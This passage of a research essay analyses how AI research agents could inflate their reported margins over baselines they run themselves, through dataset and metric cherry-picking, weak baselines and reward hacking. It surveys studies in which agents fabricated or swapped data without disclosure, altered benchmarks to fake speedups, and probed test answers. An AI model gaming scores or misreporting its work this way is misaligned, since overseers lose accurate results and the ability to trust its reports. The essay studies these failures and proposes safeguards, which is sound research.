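Suppose an agent runs its method and the strongest competitor on 13 datasets. The two methods are equally good overall, and the margin on each dataset varies independently and normally around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent reports four datasets, which it can choose in

13! / (4! × 9!) = 715

ways. If it chooses them before running anything, the expected average margin is 0. If it waits and takes the four largest margins, their expected values are 1.67, 1.16, 0.85 and 0.60, so the expected average is

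(1.67 + 1.16 + 0.85 + 0.60) / 4 = 1.07 points

| Datasets reported, out of 13 | Expected average margin (points) |
|---|---|
| best 1 | 1.67 |
| best 3 | 1.23 |
| best 4 | 1.07 |
| best 6 | 0.81 |
| best 10 | 0.37 |
| all 13 | 0 |

Dropping only the three worst results still adds 0.37 points to the average lead. Reporting only the best four also makes the lead look statistically convincing. The average lead on four datasets chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a reader who assumes the agent chose them in advance will see a lead of more than two standard deviations. The new method also has a 95% chance of winning on at least four of the 13 datasets, so the agent can nearly always show a table without a loss.

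The gap grows with the spread of the margins. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the best four margins average 3.2 points. With a gap of 1.07, a new method that is actually half a point worse than its competitor still leads by 0.57 on the best four. Correlation between datasets reduces the gap, because the agent can only exploit differences between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap falls from 1.07 to 0.76.

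### Thirteen forecasting methods

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's ranking. They compared seven classical forecasting methods and six neural networks on what they describe as 13 standard datasets (their table lists 14), including tourism, labour and traffic figures. For subsets of the datasets of each size, they ranked the methods by SMAPE, a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the true value. They then looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest.

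With three datasets, 54% of the methods could be presented as the best and 92% as one of the top three. With four, the figures were 46% and 77%. Even with six, 77% of the methods could still be presented as one of the top three. According to the abstract, going from three datasets to six lowers the risk of naming a false winner by about 40%, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. The forecasting papers that Roque and colleagues discuss typically used three to six datasets.

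Two of the neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset. A researcher could still present Informer as the best method by choosing the right five datasets, or TCN by choosing the right six. Both outranked NHITS on those selections, even though NHITS had one of the two best median ranks overall.

These results show what a researcher could report, not that anyone chose datasets this way. A rank doesn't give the size of the lead, so the 46% can't be converted into points of margin. It does suggest a limit to how much choosing datasets can help a method. If the 13 methods had been equally good, with independent results, each would have led on an average of 55 of the 715 sets of four, and nearly all could probably have been presented as the best. Fewer than half could, presumably because some methods really were worse.

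The rankings of newer forecasting models also change. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks 12 models on data that keep arriving, and the lead moved among four of them over four consecutive weeks. An agent that can choose when to test therefore has another way to affect which model wins.

Researchers often choose the number of datasets as well. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 studies of methods for selecting useful input variables, which used from 2 to 19 datasets each. Only four included a difficult cancer dataset with nine classes. The others may have left it out for good reasons, but a reader can't tell whether some left it out because their method did poorly on it.

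### When two reasonable metrics disagree

The choice of metric can reverse a result even on a single dataset. Here are the errors of two hypothetical forecasting methods over four days, with two common ways of averaging them.

| Method | Errors on the four days | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Baseline | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

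The new method does better on mean absolute error but worse on root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight by squaring the errors before averaging. Either metric can be right, since a shop may prefer to be exactly right on most days, while a power company may care most about avoiding large misses.

The value of choosing between metrics depends on how closely they agree. Suppose two metrics each give a margin with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the margins have a correlation of r. The larger of the two is on average

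√((1 − r) / π)

which is 0.56 points when the metrics are unrelated and 0.25 when r is 0.8.

Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, report a real reversal. They tested six models that predict how drugs change the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, using drugs whose chemical structures were absent from the training data. Both metrics are weighted squared errors, so lower is better. One gives more weight to genes whose activity varies little. The other, the official metric of a prediction contest, gives more weight to the genes each drug affects.

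| Model | Variance-weighted error (rank) | Contest error (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using chemistry only | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network that also uses similarity to known drugs | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average over the most similar known drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model on chemical fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
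| Average response to all known drugs | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

The two metrics rank 9 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, so Bisht and Agarwal overstate the difference when they say that the metrics rank the models almost in reverse. But the winner on one metric comes fifth on the other. Their own proposal, a neural network that uses similarity, loses to the fingerprint model by 0.0023 on the variance-weighted error and beats it by 0.012 on the contest error (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.014). An agent could therefore propose either model, choose the metric that favors it, and truthfully report a win.

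Bisht and Agarwal started with the variance-weighted error because the contest's weights were not yet available, and at first they concluded that the simple linear model was best. So a researcher can reach the wrong conclusion from a poor metric even without choosing that metric to get a particular result.

### Averages, stopping points and settings inside a metric

Even with the datasets and the metric fixed, the comparison can depend on how the agent combines the results. Suppose the baseline's error rates on two datasets are 40% and 4%, and the new method's are 44% and 2%. The new method's average error rate is 23%, one percentage point worse than the baseline's 22%. But its error rate is 1.1 times the baseline's on the first dataset and 0.5 times on the second. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.74, so the agent can report that its method cuts errors by 26%.

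An arithmetic mean of ratios can make two equal methods each look better than the other. If the new method is twice as fast as the baseline on one task and half as fast on another, its average speedup is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. Swapping the two methods gives 1.25 again. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean partly to avoid this problem. The geometric mean is 1 in this example, and the final ranking doesn't depend on which model serves as the baseline, unless some ratios are extreme enough to be capped. *fev-bench* also reports how often each model beats the others. This win rate doesn't account for the size of each win, so a method with many narrow wins and a few heavy losses can have a good win rate but a poor average error.

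The stopping point matters because training curves can cross. Wen and colleagues found that some optimizers reduce the loss quickly at first and then level off, and that rankings can flip late in training, when the learning rate falls. Rankings also depended on the total length of training. Muon did best with one to four times the standard amount of data, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. A researcher proposing Muon could train on four times the standard amount of data, one proposing Soap could train on eight times, and each could report a complete, properly tuned comparison with their own optimizer ahead of the other.

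Some metrics contain a setting that can decide the winner. One example is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other, while model B solves each of them 30% of the time. A leads 45% to 30% if each model gets one attempt per problem, but B leads 97% to 50% if each gets ten attempts and needs only one success.

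Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models led at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

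However, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) found that this reversal depends on the maximum answer length. Yang compared one trained model with its original version on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original never overtook the trained model. At 16,000 it appeared to, but the evidence was inconclusive, and at 32,000 the reversal was statistically supported. Unfinished answers count as wrong, and at 8,000 tokens the original hit the limit on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the trained model.

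Yang tested nine public models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens and found no reversal that remained significant after correction for repeated testing. On 1,060 new problems at the highest limit, two small models showed a clear reversal and two larger ones did not. So the reversal is real for some models, but less general than Yue and colleagues suggested. An agent that controls both k and the length limit could often choose which side of this dispute its results support.

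### Combining the choices

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, examined the effect of being free to make several of these choices at once. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival, using 18 datasets. They allowed nine choices of datasets (all 18, or roughly half of them, split by a property such as the number of patients), two metrics, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining datasets. That gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 defensible analyses.

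Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one analysis, and four more ranked as high as second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, still ranked as high as third. The choice of metric and datasets had the largest effect on the rankings.

Nießl and colleagues doubt that an honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so they also simulated someone who makes one decision at a time and keeps any change that helps a favoured method. This procedure brought 11 of the 13 methods to within one place of their best possible rank, usually after one or two changes. An agent could easily compute all 288 combinations, since none requires a new experiment.

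Other fields allow different amounts of this freedom. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) changed which possible links between genes counted in the test, reversing 22 of 135 comparisons between pairs of methods. This change reversed 6 of the 15 comparisons on immune tissue but none of the 15 on kidney tissue. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) varied the number of genes in the evaluation from 50 to 4,000. The agreement between the rankings from two related metrics fell from 0.83 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For two other metrics, the agreement fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

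### Why no number has to be false

Choosing datasets after seeing the results produces the regressional variant of Goodhart's law within a single report. On each dataset,

margin = average advantage + deviation on that dataset

Over all 13 datasets in the earlier example, the deviations average about zero. Over the four with the largest margins, they average 1.07 points, because selecting for a large margin also selects for a large deviation. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect occurs with any inexact measure. They use the term "non-causal cobra effect" for when an incentive leads an agent to make the effect worse through selection alone. The term fits here because the agent changes neither its method nor the baseline.

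All four reported margins can be correct, and a second researcher who repeats the four experiments may get similar results, depending on why the margins varied. Suppose 64% of the variance comes from lasting differences between datasets and 36% from chance. A repeat on the same four datasets would then give an average margin of about 0.69 points, which looks like a successful replication, while a repeat on all 13 would give about 0. The error is the implied claim that the four datasets represent the other nine, and finding it requires results from those nine.

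*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the gain from chance alone. Reporting the best of 10 random seeds raised the AUC score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second gain is about 1.6 times the first, as expected if scores are normally distributed across seeds. The gain from chance shrinks as datasets get larger. Larger datasets don't remove lasting differences in how well a method suits each dataset, so an agent can still gain by picking datasets that suit its method.

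### When a narrow comparison is fair

A defender of the agent can reply that no method works best everywhere. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) makes the same point and adds that the 10 to 15 datasets in a typical comparison are probably too few anyway. A method for forecasting monthly sales doesn't need to beat the baseline on hourly electricity data. The comparison is fair if the agent declares its scope before running anything, reports every dataset within that scope, and claims an advantage only there. The agreed full set of tasks is then smaller, and the selection gap is zero.

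When the datasets are chosen matters more than how many there are. In the example with two equal methods, four datasets declared in advance have an expected margin of 0, while the best four chosen afterwards have an expected margin of 1.07. A researcher who can't run every dataset can still choose a subset fairly. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) studies ways to do this using properties of the datasets, without the models' results. Nießl and colleagues also accept a change of metric during a study if the original one gives meaningless results and the researcher explains the change.

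Declaring the scope leaves some loopholes. An agent could declare 20 narrow scopes and write up only the one that worked, which may have been luck. Most studies reuse at least some of the same datasets, according to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), so the agent may also know in advance which ones suit its method. And if the reward depends only on the size of the margin, the same margin earns as much on four datasets as on 13, so the agent does best by declaring the narrowest scope in which it expects a large lead.

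Nießl and colleagues point out that readers of a finished study can't check when the researchers made their choices. An agent that chose its four datasets after running the experiments can describe its scope in the same words as one that chose them beforehand, so a declaration of scope is only useful if someone else received it before the experiments began.

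## Whether research agents take these routes

Rewarding the margin gives an agent reasons to weaken its baseline, leave out strong competitors and report favourable datasets. The evidence on whether agents do these things is mostly indirect. Researchers have tested how agents choose datasets and metrics, how often they cheat to raise a score, and what they do when part of the score is beyond their control. In the main studies, either someone other than the agent supplied the baseline or there was no baseline.

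### Choices made before and after the results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran the most direct test of how research agents choose datasets and metrics, using Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Neither system had been trained to increase its margin over a baseline, and neither could lower the reference scores, because Luo and colleagues supplied them for every dataset.

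Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the training data of the systems' language models. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty by making the rule more complex, adding symbols or lengthening the strings. Each system had to choose four of the datasets, which were presented in random order under meaningless names. Each dataset came with a reference score, which was lower for harder datasets.

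Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and almost as often when Luo and colleagues removed the reference scores. The list was in random order, so this amounts to choosing at random, and the expected selection gap is zero. Without reference scores, The AI Scientist-v2 chose about equally from all five difficulty levels. With them, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

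An agent maximising M − B would not necessarily share this clear bias, because a reference score of 95% leaves at most 5 points to gain, while one of 60% leaves up to 40. Luo and colleagues found that the systems did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well, but the systems chose datasets before running any experiments, so they could not know which those were.

The test of metrics had a similar limitation. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They corrupted some test labels so that the two measures disagreed. In one version, a simple model scored 68.03% on the shape-weighted measure and 71.45% on the colour-weighted one, so reporting only the higher score would raise the reported accuracy by about 3.4 points.

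Agent Laboratory didn't take advantage of this. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favourable one. When the colour-weighted measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but sometimes replaced them with measures of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. But Agent Laboratory chose its measures while planning, again before it had results.

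Another experiment did let the systems see results before choosing. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. This change would not affect a sound selection procedure, because researchers are supposed to use test data only for the final evaluation. The table shows how often each system picked the best and worst candidates in 200 trials per condition.

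| Candidate, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original test scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems selected partly on test scores, which favours lucky runs and creates a selection gap. The developers share responsibility, since they built selection steps with access to the test scores.

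Luo and colleagues also found a kind of score inflation they had not been looking for. To check whether agents cheated with the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so an honest method's expected accuracy was at most 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always mention this. These four runs beat the supplied reference scores by 20 to 30 points without a better method. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and in one of them it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason.

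These systems used language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. But the results suggest that an agent can produce a large margin just by taking a shortcut and not reporting it.

### Changing the measurement

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, but the agent could also reach some of the files used for testing, as it can in many public benchmarks. A grader outside the agent's workspace judged whether the result was correct. Separate rules checked the logs for exploits, such as editing the test code or inventing the output of a skipped step.

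Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For most models, the rate was highest on tasks about speed. In one example of such a task, which Thaman reconstructed from patterns that recurred across runs, an agent has to make a program four times as fast. The agent barely changes the program but alters the benchmark, partly by making the original program appear slower, and then reports a speedup of 5.1×. Thaman attributes 4.7× of this to the altered measurement. If this effect and the real speedup multiply, the program became only about 1.1 times as fast.

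This is the closest any of these studies comes to an agent weakening its own baseline. In the four-part split, making the original program appear slower adds to the tuning gap, because the baseline's reported time is longer than its real time. The agent gets no credit for this in Thaman's speed tasks, because only the grader's timings count. If the reward used the agent's own timings, the agent would get credit for the full 5.1×.

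Training may affect how often models do such things. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with R1-Zero's rate higher in all four groups of tasks. Among OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates. The models differ in other ways too, and Thaman doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

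Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. The median honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the smallest increases could be due to chance. An agent that has to beat a well-tuned baseline is in a similar position, since honest progress is hard and cheating is easier.

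Agents cheated far less often with less opportunity to do so. When Thaman moved the grading files out of reach and added other protections, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed. Letting an agent run its own baseline builds an opportunity to cheat into the task.

### When the agent can't change the reference points

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues used fixed values for the weak teacher's score and the ceiling when calculating PGR (performance gap recovered). They also kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces and calculated the scores on a remote server. The agents could therefore raise their reward only by raising the new method's score, M.

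Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The earlier methods might also have improved with 800 hours of tuning.

Some of the gain was real. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data after Wen and colleagues retuned its settings. Another method worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which is within random variation.

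The agents also gamed the score, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
- They worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.
- On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher.
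- On the programming data, they ran the proposed solutions to see which ones worked, which also made the teacher unnecessary.

When the researchers patched these weaknesses, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks reappeared.

This is decent evidence that when an agent can't change one part of a score, it works on the parts it can change. It's weaker evidence about baselines, because these agents never had a chance to weaken one. But tuning a baseline badly takes much less effort than working out test answers one at a time, so it would be surprising if agents under similar pressure never did it.

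### When selection reduced gaming

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) suggests the opposite. It describes a system in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. The second agent works on research tasks, such as training a model or finding a better algorithm, and sees only public scores while it works. The system then grades the second agent's final solutions on private data, and keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets a better grade than every earlier one. The underlying language models stay the same.

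The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, raising the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents for reward hacking on a type of task that had not been used to select the rewrites. The agents had to write faster versions of small GPU programs, and they saw each program's speedup over a reference version when run on its own. The researchers used the new programs to train complete models, such as GPT-2, and measured how much of the speedup remained.

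They ran this test on 38 combinations of program and model. The original agent's hacking rate was 55%, compared with 39% for the version selected about halfway through and 32% for the final version. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%. The benchmark supplied the reference programs, so none of the agents could slow them down.

The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine combinations out of 38, so part of it could be chance. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. One candidate is a reminder, included in every request for code in the final version, that a private test will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise.

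The result still shows that selecting agents on a score doesn't always make them game more. It is compatible with Anthropic's results because Anthropic's agents could check the score they were trying to raise as often as they liked, whereas the agent doing the tasks in the self-improvement study never saw the private grade. A solution that looked good only on public data would get a poor private grade. A margin over an agent-run baseline is more like the score in Anthropic's study, and probably easier to game, because the agent produces one of the two numbers.

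### How much current models differ

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks that contained an optional shortcut and asked them to maximise their score on a public test set. There was no baseline, and the agents could not edit the scoring program. In one task, the same sources of data, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general rule. This raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new users.

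AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

The definition of hacking is open to dispute, because the instructions in half of the runs asked only for a high public score, and an honest analyst might well use earlier data about the same user. But the instructions in the other half warned against such shortcuts, and the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while the rates of most other models did not change significantly. Six of the seven agents also showed they recognised the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as hacks.

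How often agents hacked depended heavily on the form of the shortcut. They hacked in 82.5% of runs on the task with repeated users. The rate was only 16.3% on another task, where the labels were coin flips and no honest method could beat chance. This seems to conflict with Thaman's finding that agents cheat more when honest work is harder. The difference in rates may be because looking up a user's earlier values resembles ordinary data analysis, while the most direct way to cheat on the coin flips was to copy the public answers, which the instructions forbade. Leaving a baseline at its default settings also looks like ordinary work, so the higher rate may be the better guide to how agents would treat baselines.

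Newer models vary even more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for some other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model could matter as much as the design of the reward.

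However, these figures measure cheating in a broad sense. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. A model that rarely does such things may still neglect its baselines. Running a competing method once at its default settings breaks no rule, so a test for cheating would probably not count it.

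The figures also describe the models before anyone has trained them on a margin. A low starting rate delays the spread of a habit that training rewards, but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Suppose each round of training raises the odds that an agent weakens its baseline by 10%. An agent that starts out weakening its baseline 20% of the time would reach 50% after about 15 rounds, and one that starts at 0.8% would reach it after about 51.

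Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports coding experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid didn't study baselines, but Anthropic's automated researchers post their findings and code where other agents can read them. If one of them posted a large margin over a weak baseline, others might copy the comparison.

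### Deliberate cases and Goodhart's law

Several of these cases fit the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. An agent produces a causal Goodhart effect when it makes the old program appear slower or skips tuning the baseline. Anthropic's agents produced a regressional effect when they tried many seeds and kept the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 similarly picked experiments by their test scores, but there is less reason to call that adversarial, because its developers had included those scores in the selection step.

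The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of intent. Among models whose reasoning is visible, Thaman found that 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification. The models usually described the exploit as an efficient way to complete the task, not as cheating. So an agent can knowingly take a shortcut without regarding it as dishonest. This evidence is imperfect because written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

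Whether an agent weakens its baseline on purpose hardly affects the reward, but it does affect which fixes work. A clear rule and enough compute will probably help an agent that forgets to tune its baseline, but one that is trying to raise the margin may follow the rule and then choose a weaker competitor or a more favourable dataset, much as Anthropic's agents found new hacks after each patch.

### The missing experiment

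The most useful experiment would train an agent with its margin over a baseline it runs itself as the reward, and track the quality of that baseline against an independent reference. None of the studies reviewed did this, although a developer may have done it without publishing the results.

Current practice makes such an experiment less likely, because developers have good reasons to keep the baseline away from the agent. For example, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for research agents to remember earlier attempts. On one of its two benchmarks, the evaluator measures how much faster the agent's program is than a standard version, and rejects code that fails its checks for cheating. On the other, it places the agent's score on a scale from a do-nothing submission to the threshold for a gold medal. This setup makes the scores more reliable,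 but it produces no data on how agents treat baselines they build themselves.

The missing experiment could work like this:

1. An independent team takes a set of tasks with several known methods, tunes every method properly and keeps the scores secret.
2. Researchers train two groups of agents that start from the same model. Agents in both groups propose a new method and also choose, tune and report a baseline. One group's reward is its margin over its own baseline, and the other's is its margin over the secret score of the strongest competitor.
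3. At regular points during training, the researchers compare the agents' baselines with the secret scores.

With the secret scores, the researchers could calculate the omission gap and the tuning gap separately. To get the selection gap, they would also have to run the agent's method and baseline, exactly as the agent set them up, on the full set of tasks.

Both the agents rewarded for beating their own baseline and those whose reward doesn't depend on it would need a separate compute allowance for the baseline. Otherwise, the second group might also neglect the baseline to save compute for the new method, which could hide the effect of the reward. If baselines with separate allowances got worse only in the first group, the reward would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with one allowance for both the baseline and the new method would show how much worse baselines get when agents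 can save compute by neglecting them.

The researchers should also check how well the reported margins rank the new methods, because a gap between reported and true margins can do more harm in training if it varies between attempts than if it is constant.

If the baselines' shortfalls have a standard deviation of 3 points, the experiment would need about 140 independent attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the 5% significance level. The main cost would be training. Attempts by the same agent share its habits, so the researchers would have to train several agents in each group to separate the effect of the reward from the quirks of one training run.

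A version without training would take less compute. Researchers could have an existing agent make several hundred attempts, each with its own baseline, and compare the baselines in the attempts with the largest margins to those in the rest. This would show how strongly selecting for large margins favours weak baselines that the agent already produces, but not whether training would teach it to produce more of them.

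## Whether rules and audits can make the margin reliable

A developer who wants to keep the margin as a reward can let the agent run both the baseline and its own method, and add rules for how it must run them. Most of these rules already exist, either as advice to human researchers or as safeguards in systems that train models to write fast code.

### Equal tuning budgets and the choice of search space

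One rule is to give the baseline as many tuning trials as the new method. For two identical methods with 50 trials each, this reduces the expected margin to zero, but only if both searches cover equally good settings. Suppose the agent tunes the baseline over a range of settings where scores vary just as much but average 2 points lower. The expected margin is then 2 points, whether each method gets five trials or 500.

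Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this problem "hyperparameter deception". Researchers can conclude that method J beats method K after searching one range of settings, and the opposite after searching another. As an example, the paper repeats a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image classifier. With only the learning rate tuned, SGD, the simplest standard optimizer, gave higher accuracy than Adam. The difference practically disappeared when they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam that the original comparison had left at its default.

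Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus ε. If ε is very large, the divisor hardly changes, and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum. SGD appeared better because Adam's search left out large values of ε. Statistical significance and replication don't protect against this, because they only show that repeating the same search gives the same result.

Cooper and colleagues study defences by imagining a demon that can run searches with any ranges and random seeds, delete results it dislikes, and show an observer the rest. The demon represents the worst case of the choices that honest researchers make arbitrarily, but an agent trained to increase its margin could behave fairly similarly. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe against a demon with compute time t if the demon can't make it reach both "J beats K" and "J does not beat K" at will.

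They prove that a modified random search has this property:

1. Run K × R trials, each with settings drawn at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Split the trials into R groups of K.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group in the usual way, by looking at its best results.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all R groups agree on it. Otherwise, conclude nothing.

The proof needs a limit on how much the allowed distributions can differ. Suppose no setting is more than e^γ times as likely under one allowed distribution as under another. With time measured in trials, the procedure is safe if

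R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

A demon with 100 times the compute therefore requires only ten times as many groups. But R also grows exponentially with γK. With K = 10 and a demon that can run 1,000 trials, an honest researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials, if likelihoods can differ by a factor of at most 1.1. If they can differ by a factor of 2, the researcher needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon can run.

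If one distribution excludes settings that another includes, no number of groups is enough. This happened in the Adam example, where one search fixed ε and the other varied it. The guarantee is meaningful only if someone other than the agent restricts the search spaces.

Cooper and colleagues also tried a looser version on the same optimizers, with 200 trials for each. They took 10,000 random subsamples of the results and recorded the majority conclusion in each. In 78.8% of the subsamples, the conclusion was that SGD does not beat Adam. They could accept that conclusion under a rule requiring 75% agreement, but could draw no conclusion under one requiring 80%. A reward based on such a rule would often give no signal when two methods are close.

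The guarantee also doesn't establish which method is better. If every group searches the baseline over the same poor range, they will all agree on the wrong winner. The paper's advice is to widen each range until performance starts to get worse. An auditor can check this, because if the baseline's best setting lies at the edge of its range, that range probably needs to be wider. The check can't reveal a setting that the agent never varied, such as ε.

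### Declaring the comparison in advance

The developer can also require the agent to declare its competitors, datasets and metrics before it runs anything. The declaration has to be binding for this to work in a reward, so the developer calculates the margin over the best declared competitor on every declared dataset and counts a missing result as a loss. This removes the part of the selection gap that comes from choosing after seeing the results.

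The rule helps less if the agent already knows which datasets suit its method. In the example with 13 datasets, an agent that has already run the comparison once can declare its four best datasets "in advance" and still expect 0.69 points from repeating the comparison on them. An agent can also learn to favor such datasets through reinforcement learning, without a secret trial run.

Declaration does even less to prevent omission. In the example with four competitors, the agent can declare all but the strongest, stick to that list, and still have an omission gap of 2 points. So someone has to judge whether the list is complete. If the judge adds the missing competitor and lets the attempt continue, the agent loses nothing by leaving it out. A judge who notices the omission half the time cuts the average gap to 1 point, but an incomplete list still earns a higher average reward than a complete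 one.

The judge therefore has to penalise incomplete lists, so if it makes a mistake, an honest agent could lose reward for leaving out a method that doesn't apply to the task. If the judge is a language model, it may also overlook the same recent methods as the agent. Having a separate agent build a competitor, as Ellington and colleagues did, would catch only the large omissions.

People find this rule easier to follow when they write the declaration themselves. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) compares set-ups for agents that speed up programs, for instance with and without an extra tool. Its protocol specifies which comparisons to run, which statistical tests to use and what the report must contain. Of 48 comparisons, 6 showed a significant change in speed. Without such a protocol, a researcher could have published those 6 and left out the other 42.

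### Auditing papers, logs and code

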